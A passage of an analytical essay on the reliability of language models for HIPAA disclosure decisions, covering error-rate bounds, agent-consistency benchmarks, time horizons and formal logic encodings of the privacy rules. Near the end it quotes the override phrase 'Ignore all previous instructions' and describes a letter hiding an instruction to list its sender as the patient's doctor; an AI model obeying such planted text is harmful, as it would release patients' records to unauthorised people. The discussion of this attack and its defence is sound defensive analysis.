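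The standards don't define a function for a machine to compute. A developer could build a machine that always returned the same list of "necessary" documents for the same records request, but an inspector could compare that list only with the opinions of people who had thought about the request. Faster computers or better training wouldn't change this, because the regulations leave the decision to the people handling the case, and HHS may review it later.

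Lawmakers could replace the standards with rules. For example, they could require at least 20 people to fit every description in a shared record, or list the documents an insurer may see for each operation. Programs could then make many more of the decisions, but they might approve the former mayor's record for sharing because 20 people fit her recorded description, even though everyone in the area knew who she was. The department already accepts some mistakes of this kind in the Safe Harbor list, which is why it added the condition about actual knowledge.

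A model may still be useful for the judgements. It could point out that "former mayor" might identify the patient, or suggest which pages an insurer doesn't need. For that work the hospital should compare it with a trained privacy officer, whose decisions other officers can review and sometimes dispute.

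## Stating how reliable a model is

To compare a model with a privacy officer, a hospital needs to know how often each makes mistakes. A vendor can report a *measured error rate*, claiming that its model is wrong in at most a certain share of cases like those it tested. A *guarantee* is a very different claim, that a machine is right for every input in a stated range.

The adder's answers are guaranteed because inspecting its columns covers every sum that fits on the display. The guarantee holds only while the wires work, the keypad sends the right digits and the owner wants addition.

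Testing alone can also provide a guarantee when someone can try every input, as with a repeatable program for HIPAA's ZIP code rule. Nobody can try every request that a hospital's staff might type into a language model, so the evidence for the model is a sample, which supports a weaker claim than most people expect.

### A thousand tests without an error

Suppose the hospital picks 1,000 past requests at random, and its lawyers find that the model handled every one correctly. If the model's true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a perfect score is

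(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

A model that is wrong once in a thousand cases on average still has a 37% chance of a perfect score on a test of 1,000 cases. At an error rate of 0.3%, the chance falls to 5%, so statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound on the error rate of a model that gets a perfect score on this test. For n cases without an error, the bound is about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05 when the error rate p is roughly 3/n.

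The 95% describes the test. A model with an error rate above 0.3% would fail at least one of the 1,000 cases at least 95% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular model's error rate is below 0.3%, since that also depends on how accurate models of this kind usually are.

If the hospital makes 10,000 disclosures a day, an error rate of 0.3% means 30 wrong disclosures a day, and the perfect score doesn't rule this out.

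| Tests without an error | 95% upper bound | Errors not ruled out at 10,000 disclosures a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 a day |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 a day |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | About 1 every three days |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 every hundred days |

The three million cases in the last row are too many for lawyers to mark. At five minutes a case, marking them would take 250,000 hours, or 125 years for one lawyer working 2,000 hours a year.

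A single mistake in the 1,000 cases raises the bound to about 0.47%. If the vendor then trains the model on the case it missed, the vendor would need 1,000 new cases to bring the bound back down, because the model has now been trained on an answer from the original test.

### A thousand steps in a row

Errors also add up within a task. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish a 1,000-step process without an error only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A long medical record could easily contain 1,000 names, dates and places for a model to remove. To get through 99% of such records without missing anything, the model could miss only about one item in 100,000. Showing that it is this reliable would take a test of about 300,000 items without a miss.

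This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nothing repairs a mistake. A model that rereads the record may catch what it missed, in which case 37% is too pessimistic. An early mistake can also make every later step worse. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) repeatedly gave identical instructions to *agents*, systems in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, usually by calling other software. It compared which tools the agents called, in what order and with what inputs. About 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps. Not every difference is an error, but it makes sense to check an agent's first steps most carefully.

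### Running the same task again

Most published scores come from one attempt at each task, so they don't show whether a model that succeeded would succeed again. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure this. Their benchmark has an agent act as a customer service worker for a shop or an airline. The agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and a second language model plays the customer. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct outcome.

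The researchers ran each task several times and calculated *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. The older measure pass@k gives the chance that *at least one* of k attempts succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts. For k = 4, its pass@4 is 100%, since only two attempts failed and any four must include a success. Its pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. A programmer who can test several drafts and keep the best one cares about pass@k. A hospital can't take back a disclosure and try again, so it should ask for pass^k.

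GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, completed 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 2% if it had an independent 61% chance of success on every attempt at every task, and 61% if it had always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the others. The real figure lies between these, so some of its failures came from tasks it could rarely do and some from chance.

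Researchers have since extended the benchmark. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, which varies the simulated customer's personality and adds a telehealth service. *SEATauBench* (2026) adapts another successor, τ²-bench, to Southeast Asian languages. It also divides pass^3 by the success rate on one attempt, which gives 1 for an agent that always repeats its successes.

The largest recent study of this kind is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the setting was available. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, the task's consistency score is

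(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 for consistency, while one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. Two agents that each complete 60% of all tasks can therefore get very different consistency scores. A hospital can give the failed tasks to a person if an agent fails on the same 40% every time, but it can't tell in advance which tasks to reassign if the agent fails on a different 40% each day.

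Consistency was low across all 15 models. Overall reliability, which combined consistency with other measures, had improved only slightly in 24 months, although accuracy had risen a lot. Reliability had improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke rules much less often, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

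*ChiProgramBench* (2026) tested still newer models as agents that had to rebuild circuits by experimenting on the circuits' pins. GPT-6 Astra passed both of two trials on 27.8% of the 18 tasks, and on 38.9% when it received guidance about the circuit's function. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both on 33.3%, with or without guidance. These figures reflect difficulty as well as inconsistency, because a task that an agent fails twice also counts against it. The gap between an agent's two scores on the same task is a better measure of inconsistency. Without guidance, this gap averaged about 15 percentage points for Astra and 16 for Opus. Two weaker models had small gaps only because they scored close to zero both times.

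### How the required success rate changes the claim

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely quoted measure called the *time horizon*. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and an agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate changes as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50% or 80%. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the agent is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent takes.

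In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours and that METR itself calls values above 16 hours unreliable. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. The same model can therefore fairly be described as able to do two days' work or a morning's work, depending on the success rate required.

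Even 80% is far too low for releasing medical records. METR doesn't report a horizon at 99%, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending METR's curve through the two figures for Mythos gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for the systems, so the curve is least trustworthy at the short task lengths where the hospital would need it.

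Time horizons also come from tasks that a program can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Deciding the "minimum necessary" for an insurer is probably more like the tasks that require judgement than like fixing a program, so a long time horizon in software is weak evidence of how well a model would do it.

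### When the figures stop applying

The 3/n bound holds only if future cases come from the same mix as the test cases. Suppose a model is wrong on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 20% of unusual ones, such as those involving a patient's relatives. If 1% of the test cases are unusual, its error rate on the test is about 0.3%. At a hospital where 10% of requests are unusual, the same model is wrong about 2.1% of the time, seven times as often.

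In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the gap between tests and real work is large. Using OpenAI's figures on its internal research tasks, he finds that the tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time are much shorter than the trend in METR's horizons would predict. He attributes the gap to benchmark builders' preference for tasks with clear instructions and a definite answer, which a program can mark. Naam is a commentator making a case, and research inside OpenAI differs from office work, but his explanation applies to both.

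The answer key can also be wrong. Rabanser's team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Every model's accuracy improved on the corrected set.

The bound also assumes independent tests. A vendor that writes 50 questions and rewords each one 20 times has 1,000 tests, but a model that knows the answer to a question may well get all 20 versions right. The 1,000 tests could therefore provide little more evidence than 50 independent ones, for which the bound is about 6%. METR's results show how strongly errors can cluster. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, each run six times, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Repeated runs like these provide much more evidence about the tasks tested than about the next one.

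*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents' behavior. An agent based on the open model Llama-405B scored 0.348 for consistency when it repeated a task, but 0.071 across different tasks. The gap was much smaller for the more advanced models in the study.

Errors can also cluster in time. A system that handles every disclosure wrongly on one day a year, perhaps after a faulty software change, has an average error rate of 0.27%. That is just under the bound from 1,000 perfect tests, but it means 10,000 wrong disclosures in one day, and a sample from any other week would include none of them.

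A model's reliability also depends on how its instructions are worded. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task's instructions in five ways that kept the meaning. Most models still performed well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of the data, but many did worse on reworded instructions. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ambiguous instructions made the inputs that agents gave their tools 28% less consistent, a bigger effect than the choice of model. A model may therefore do better on test questions that lawyers have carefully drafted than on hurried messages from a hospital's clerks.

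Finally, test results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. When a vendor releases a newer version, it is probably better on average, but it may fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. A hospital should keep a set of private test cases to rerun after every update, and add new ones as its work changes. It should also ask the vendor to announce updates so that it knows when to rerun the tests.

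### Clerks make mistakes too

A vendor can fairly object that the hospital doesn't require its clerks to pass three million tests without an error. Clerks misread dates, attach the wrong file and forget the rules. If a model makes fewer mistakes than they do, rejecting it because it isn't perfect would harm patients' privacy.

This is a good argument if the vendor has error rates for both the model and the people doing the same work. A general estimate of how often people make office errors isn't enough, because the rate depends on the work, how hard the cases are and what counts as a mistake. METR's new tasks include one direct comparison, in which models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That doesn't show that clerks are better than models at handling medical records. To compare them, the hospital has to give clerks and the model the same cases and have lawyers mark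 the answers without knowing whose they are.

If clerks are wrong 1% of the time and the model 0.5%, the hospital needs about 4,700 cases from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The hospital should also count serious errors separately, because sending a psychiatric record to the patient's employer is worse than sending an unnecessary page to an insurer.

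A model can have the same error rate as people but distribute its mistakes differently. Suppose one clerk in a hundred wrongly believes that a patient's age can stay in a shared record when it is over 89. If the clerks divide the work equally, 1% of the records of patients over 89 go out with the age in them. If a single model does all the work and has learned the same wrong rule, all of those records go out with the age in them. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they share any false rule the model learned in training.

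This also weakens the common safeguard of checking twice. If two clerks check each record and each independently misses 1% of the problems, both miss only one in 10,000. But a second copy of a model may miss the same problems as the first. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined 8,000 agent runs and found that agents that acted the same way each time were more often right overall, but less often right on the hardest questions. Models were consistent on a hard question in 61 cases, and the scoring marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 answers were correct but worded differently, which leaves roughly 36 cases in which a model was consistently wrong and asking it again would not have helped.

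Clerks aren't fully independent either, since they attend the same training and may all read the same mistaken memo. A shared fault is also easier to find, like the adder's cut wire, but that helps the hospital only if someone checks for it before the model has processed thousands of records.

### Whether reliability requires an explicit rule

A machine's reliability depends on its outputs, while an explicit rule gives people a way to find out what those outputs will be. People who contrast language models with calculators usually conclude that a model must be unreliable because it contains no explicit rule, but this doesn't follow. The Sinclair Scientific executed an explicit rule and was often inaccurate. A neural network that nobody can interpret could happen to give the right total for every pair of eight-digit numbers. It would be exactly as reliable as the adder, although its owner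 would have no way of showing this.

Real models are already quite accurate at some tasks that nobody wrote them a rule for. GPT-5.5, for example, multiplies four-digit numbers quite accurately. This accuracy is more than luck, because training rewards correct answers.

The lack of an explicit rule is some evidence that a model is unreliable, and it suggests where to look for errors. Training corrects a model only on the cases it contains, so a model without the general rule is likely to fail where those cases were few, or where two similar inputs need different answers. The small models that compared 110 cm with 1.2 m did badly for this reason when the quantities were close. But the lack of a rule is weak evidence compared with a direct test. If a model handles thousands of requests correctly on days 29 to 32, how it was made gives the hospital little reason to keep worrying about the 30-day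 deadline.

The missing rule matters more when the rule changes. When Yao's team removed the written policy from GPT-4o's instructions, the model's success rate on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. The researchers suggest that most of its successes had come from common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. An agent that gets the shop's policy right without consulting it will look reliable until the shop adopts a policy that nobody would guess. With an ordinary program, a programmer can change one line and know that the new rule applies everywhere.

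τ-bench could also miss the difference between following a policy and reaching the same result. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent may process a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires, and still receive full marks because the database ends up correct. A hospital could make the same mistake if it checked which records went out but not whether the model had looked for the patient's authorisation.

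The hospital could learn more from the same tests if it knew the model's mechanism. Suppose its 1,000 perfect tests cover the 30-day deadline in 50 kinds of request, with 20 tests of each. Taken separately, 20 tests leave an upper bound of about 14% on the error rate for each kind, and the model might handle one rare kind badly. If researchers showed that a single mechanism applies the deadline in all 50, the other 980 tests would count as evidence about that kind too. The remaining risk would be that the model misreads the request before the mechanism applies the deadline. The practical value of Davies's causal systematicity is that it gives the hospital a reason to expect success on some cases to carry over to others, though it doesn't make any answer more accurate.

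For very small error rates, testing can't replace knowledge of how a system works. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To show by testing alone that an aircraft meets this target, engineers would have to fly it for three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, without a catastrophe. They instead argue from the design, using what they know about how often each part fails and what happens when it does. Nobody can yet make such an argument for a language model's decisions about patient records.

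So the lack of an explicit rule mainly makes a model's reliability harder to establish, and nobody can establish an error rate as low as one in a million before the model is in use. How much this matters depends on what happens to the model's answers. Rabanser's team argues that more autonomous systems should meet a higher standard, since a person who reviews a draft can catch some of its errors. A bound of 0.3% on the error rate may be good enough for letters that a privacy officer reads before they go out, but it would be much harder to defend for a system that releases 10,000 records a day on its own.

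## Moving part of a rule into ordinary code

A hospital can have a language model read each request and pass the facts to an ordinary program, which applies the rule. The rule is written in the program's code, so an inspector can read how the program counts 30 days, and nobody has to estimate its accuracy from a sample.

### A model with a calculator

Many language models already do arithmetic this way. To add two numbers, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as add(68, 57). Software around the model detects the request, runs a calculator and inserts the result, 125, into the text. The model continues writing from there.

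The calculator puts every sum the model sends it through the same adder, so the whole system has the common mechanism that Davies required. The adder's rule is also explicit. The model may have no such mechanism of its own, and without the calculator it would use whatever method it learned in training. So the system follows the rule of addition only for the sums that the model sends to the calculator.

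Tanswell and Berg accept that outside tools improve a model's answers but point out that the model still has to send the right query and report the result correctly. Suppose a patient dates a request for her records 3/2/2026. An American hospital should read this as 2 March, so the reply is due on 1 April. If the model reads it as 3 February, the date program will calculate correctly from the wrong date and return 5 March.

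### Writing HIPAA as logic

Computer scientists were translating HIPAA into logic long before language models could handle a request. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Helen Nissenbaum, turned parts of Nissenbaum's theory of privacy into a formal language. Rules in this language can refer to the person the information is about, how it is sent, and past and future actions. They tried it on a handful of HIPAA's clauses.

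Vanderbilt's hospital wanted a system that could check messages and would be easy to maintain, according to *A prolog based HIPAA online compliance auditor* (Ho and Sundaram, 2008). In *A Formalization of HIPAA for a Medical Messaging System*, Lam, Mitchell and Sundaram (2009) translated three sections of the regulations into a fragment of Prolog, a programming language in which programs consist of logical rules. They also built a prototype that checks whether a message is lawful.

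DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, went much further. They describe a disclosure in terms of its sender p₁, its recipient p₂, the patient q, the type of information t and the purpose u. They also distinguish the roles a person holds from the one they are acting in, because a nurse may also be a patient's mother.

One clause of HIPAA, section 164.506(c)(2), lets a hospital disclose patient information "for treatment activities of a health care provider". In slightly simplified notation, their translation is

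activerole(p₁, covered-entity) ∧ activerole(p₂, provider(q)) ∧ (t ∈ phi) ∧ (u ∈ treatment(p₂))

The symbol ∧ means "and". The clause permits a disclosure if the sender is acting as an organisation that HIPAA covers, the recipient is acting as the patient's health care provider, the information is protected health information (phi), and the purpose is treatment by the recipient. Purposes form a hierarchy in which a blood test counts as treatment.

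Other clauses restrict disclosures. For example, a hospital generally needs the patient's authorisation before it discloses psychotherapy notes. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the permissions, and N₁, N₂ and so on are the restrictions, a disclosure is lawful when

(P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ …) ∧ (N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ …)

Here ∨ means "or". At least one clause must permit the disclosure, and the disclosure must satisfy every restriction. DeYoung and colleagues translated 84 HIPAA clauses this way: 58 permissions, 7 restrictions and 19 exceptions. The clauses include the duty to answer patients' requests for their records on time. The team's full report, *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (2010), leaves out sections that don't say which particular disclosures are lawful.

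The translation also exposed gaps in the law. HIPAA lets a hospital give information to a public health authority to control a disease, but DeYoung and colleagues could not find out whether the authority may then use it for anything else. They also found a loophole in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law they translated at the same time. The Act limits what a company may do with customer data it receives from a bank, but as written it doesn't limit a second company that gets the same data from the first.

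### What the logicians left to people

Somebody has to supply the inputs to the formula for treatment, even though the formula looks as exact as the wiring of an adder. Another clause lets a hospital tell the police about a death it suspects resulted from a crime. DeYoung's team translated the suspicion into a single symbol, "believes-death-may-be-result-of-crime", and left people to decide whether it is true. People also have to decide the truth of the symbol that records what information a message contains, and every HIPAA clause the team translated depends on that symbol.

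The team estimated how much human checking each clause would need. A hospital could enforce 17 of the 84 without checking individual disclosures if it standardised its documents and organised its work suitably. For example, an information desk with access only to the patient directory can't disclose anything else. Another 30 would need a little checking by trained non-expert staff, and the remaining 37 would need substantial work by medical or legal experts. Because a doctor in an emergency can't wait for this, the team proposed that the software assume the uncertain facts are true, release the record, and leave the checking for later.

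Even deciding what a record contains can take medical knowledge. *Understanding the Challenges with Medical Data Segmentation* (Chan, Lam and Mitchell, 2013) describes a record from which a program has removed the diagnosis "HIV positive". The list of medications still includes AZT, a drug for treating HIV, and a doctor's letter mentions thrush, an infection common in people with weakened immune systems. A reader can still work out the diagnosis from these details.

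### Exact code and misread facts

A language model could fill much of this gap by reading a letter and reporting who wants which information and why. The clause on treatment needs four facts. If the model gets each one right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right 96.1% of the time (0.99⁴). At 10,000 requests a day, about 390 would reach the program with at least one wrong fact, even if the code itself were exact.

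The errors may not be independent, because a model that misunderstands a letter may get several facts wrong at once. That would make all four facts slightly more likely to be right, up to 99% of the time if the errors always came together. At worst, the errors never overlap, so the four error rates of 1% add up to 4% and all four facts are right 96% of the time, which is about the same as with independent errors.

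A wrong fact doesn't always change the verdict. With independent errors, the treatment clause taken alone gives these results:

| Conditions that really hold | Possible mistake | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| All four | The program refuses a permitted disclosure | 3.9% |
| Three | The program permits a disclosure that the clause doesn't cover | 0.97% |
| Two | The same | 0.01% |

A permission therefore fails mostly by refusing too much, because the program needs every condition to be met before it approves a request. With a restriction, the usual failure is allowing too much. If the model overlooks the psychotherapy notes in a file, the program doesn't check for the patient's authorisation, and that single mistake can release the notes.

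Some mistakes don't change the verdict because another clause leads to the same one. HIPAA permits disclosures for a hospital's own billing as well as for treatment, so confusing the two may not change whether a disclosure is permitted. The confusion could still matter elsewhere, because the "minimum necessary" requirement applies to disclosures for payment but not to disclosures to a provider for treatment.

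The hospital can also give the model less to read. Its staff directory already records who is a nurse, and its mail system records when a request arrived. The model can't misread facts that the program takes from these sources, although the directory may contain errors.

### Keeping the model out of the decision

Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, take this idea nearly as far as it can go. In their design, a clinic's staff use an assistant based on a language model to find documents. An ordinary program, which they call a gate, stands between the model and the records. For each document, the gate checks:

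1. whether the person asking has an active role, such as nurse, that is valid in the setting where they are working;
2. whether the document's label lists that role among those allowed to see it;
3. whether the person is assigned to the patient, if the document is of a kind that requires this.

If any check fails, the gate withholds the document from the model, so the model can't reveal it. Otherwise, the model receives the document. The gate never reads the request, so nobody can get a document by wording a question cleverly.

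The researchers tested the gate by having each of 24 invented people request each of 105 invented documents, which required 2,520 decisions. The gate matched the expected result every time, permitting 259 requests and refusing 2,261. The expected results came from the same labels and assignments that the gate used, so the test shows that the code does what its designers intended but can't show that their policy was a good one.

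Other researchers also put the controls outside the model. Thornton and colleagues describe AirGapAgent, a 2024 system that limits the information a conversational assistant receives. They also describe newer defences that restrict what an agent may do with the data it reads. A 2025 project called Permissioned LLMs instead builds access control into the model by training a separate add-on for each group of users. Such a control would be harder for an inspector to read than the gate's short list of checks.

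### Letting a model write the labels

The gate depends on its labels, and a hospital has too many documents for its privacy officer to label by hand. A language model could instead label each document once. Thornton and colleagues tested this with six models, running one of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each configuration labelled all 105 documents five times, with identical instructions. The researchers passed these labels to the same gate and compared its decisions with those based on the human labels.

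| Model | Role lists that matched | Wrongly released | Wrongly refused | Decisions that varied over five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

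The first three columns of figures come from the first round. Every wrong decision in that round came from the list of roles allowed to see a document. The models did better at labelling how sensitive a document was, matching 78% to 86% of the human labels. But a simple table giving the usual level for each of the 21 document types would have matched 100 of the 105 labels, or 95%, because most types in the collection, such as prescriptions and salary letters, had only one level of sensitivity.

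One person wrote the human labels, so some of the mismatches may be reasonable disagreements. GPT-5.4 wrongly released nine documents in each of the five rounds, which looks more like a difference in how it applied the policy than random error. The variation between rounds doesn't depend on whether the person or the model was right. Opus 4.8 caused between 34 and 57 wrongful releases, depending on which round's labels were used. The Claude models ran at their default settings, so random sampling may explain part of this, but the OpenAI models also varied, even with the temperature set to zero wherever possible.

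Taking the majority label from the five rounds barely helped. Opus 4.8 made 33 wrongful releases and Sonnet 5 made 66, which was more than Sonnet made in any individual round. Thornton and colleagues conclude that more capable models won't solve the problem, because a document doesn't contain the clinic's decision about who may see it. They are right about the missing decision, although their instructions gave the models only general guidance about roles. A hospital could give the model a full list of which roles may see each type of document. Once that list exists, an ordinary program can apply it, and the model only has to recognise the document's type.

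The researchers also asked the models to judge the 214 court cases about HIPAA from PrivaCI-Bench without the gate. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4-mini, got 87.8% right but permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. The experiments did not include the newest models of autumn 2026, which may do better.

The design has limits even with perfect labels. It releases or withholds each document as a whole, so a nurse who is allowed to see one page can see all of it. It depends on users being honest and on the hospital having identified them correctly. It controls only what the model receives, so the assistant can still misreport a document that the gate correctly released.

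### Whether translation is the weak link

Tanswell and Berg raise a more general objection to combining a language model with exact software. Programs called proof checkers verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. Most proofs are written in ordinary mathematical prose, so researchers are training language models to translate them into formal language, a process called *autoformalisation*. Tanswell and Berg argue that even if the checker never makes a mistake, the result is only as trustworthy as the translation.

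If the checker rejects a proof, the original may still have been sound, because a valid proof is easy to spoil in translation. An approval is better evidence, since a garbled proof will seldom pass by chance. But the model might have added an assumption or made the theorem trivial when translating it. People could read the formal version to make sure, but they would again be watching for rare errors in a machine's work, which people do badly.

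Tanswell and Berg quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer, who takes the opposing view and argues that a model's unreliability doesn't matter when it writes formal proofs of "theorems we have already stated". If people have written the theorem in the formal language, the model can't change what it has to prove. It may produce a hundred bad proofs, and the checker will reject them all. People have to inspect only the statement of the theorem, which they can reuse for every attempt.

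For HIPAA, the answer depends on what the model is translating. The regulations are like Ringer's theorem. Lawyers and programmers can translate them once, inspect the result and apply it to every disclosure. Stanford's *HIPAA as Logic Program* makes this inspection easier by setting the Prolog code beside the legal text, one statement at a time. Tanswell and Berg doubt that checking a formal text is any easier than checking the original. Their doubt is reasonable for a proof that people will use once, but a hospital that makes 10,000 disclosures a day can justify spending weeks checking a few hundred lines of code.

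The inspection would have to be careful. In the Prolog version of section 164.502(a), which Chan and colleagues reproduce, an action is permitted if it meets this condition:

from a covered entity, patient information, (permission A; permission B; requirement C)

I have put the names into plain words, but the punctuation is Prolog's: a comma means "and", and a semicolon means "or".

If a programmer left out the parentheses, the Prolog program would approve any action that met requirement C, even if it met none of the other conditions. Someone who knew only the law or only Prolog could easily miss this. Someone also has to check the code again whenever the law changes. Stanford's version follows the regulations as they stood in February 2006.

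The model has to translate the facts of each case from a new letter, and nobody can reuse the result. There is also no counterpart to the proof checker. A program can reject a purpose that isn't on its list, but it can't tell whether someone who claims to want a record for treatment really does. Tanswell and Berg's objection therefore applies much more strongly to the model's reading of each case than to a carefully inspected translation of the law.

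They also warn that people may try to deceive the translator, for example by hiding the words "Ignore all previous instructions" in a proof. A hospital faces the same danger if its model takes facts from a letter sent by the person requesting the record. The letter might contain a hidden instruction to list the sender as the patient's doctor. Privacy Conductor avoids this particular attack by taking the sender's role from the clinic's system.

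### What the code cannot decide

This arrangement suits the computable parts of HIPAA. A program can work out when a reply is due, replace a ZIP code with 000, or stop a billing clerk from opening psychiatric notes. The hospital can then test the model on a narrower task, such as finding the date on a letter, where lawyers and clerks will nearly always agree on the right answer.

Moving part of a rule into code helps much less with a standard such as "minimum necessary". A programmer can add a symbol meaning "this is no more than the purpose requires", but someone still has to decide whether that is true. If the hospital asks a language model to decide, the program will apply the model's answer exactly, but the decision will be no more reliable than the model's judgement. The formal record may make it look more reliable than it is.

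Privacy Conductor doesn't solve this problem either, because its gate doesn't check the purpose of a request. A billing clerk assigned to a patient can open the same insurance documents whether the insurer has asked about one scan or a whole year of treatment.

Code can still enforce a judgement after someone has made it. Whether a clerk or a model prepares a routine claim, a program can block any document the privacy officer hasn't approved for that kind of claim. It can also hold an unusual request until the officer decides what to send.
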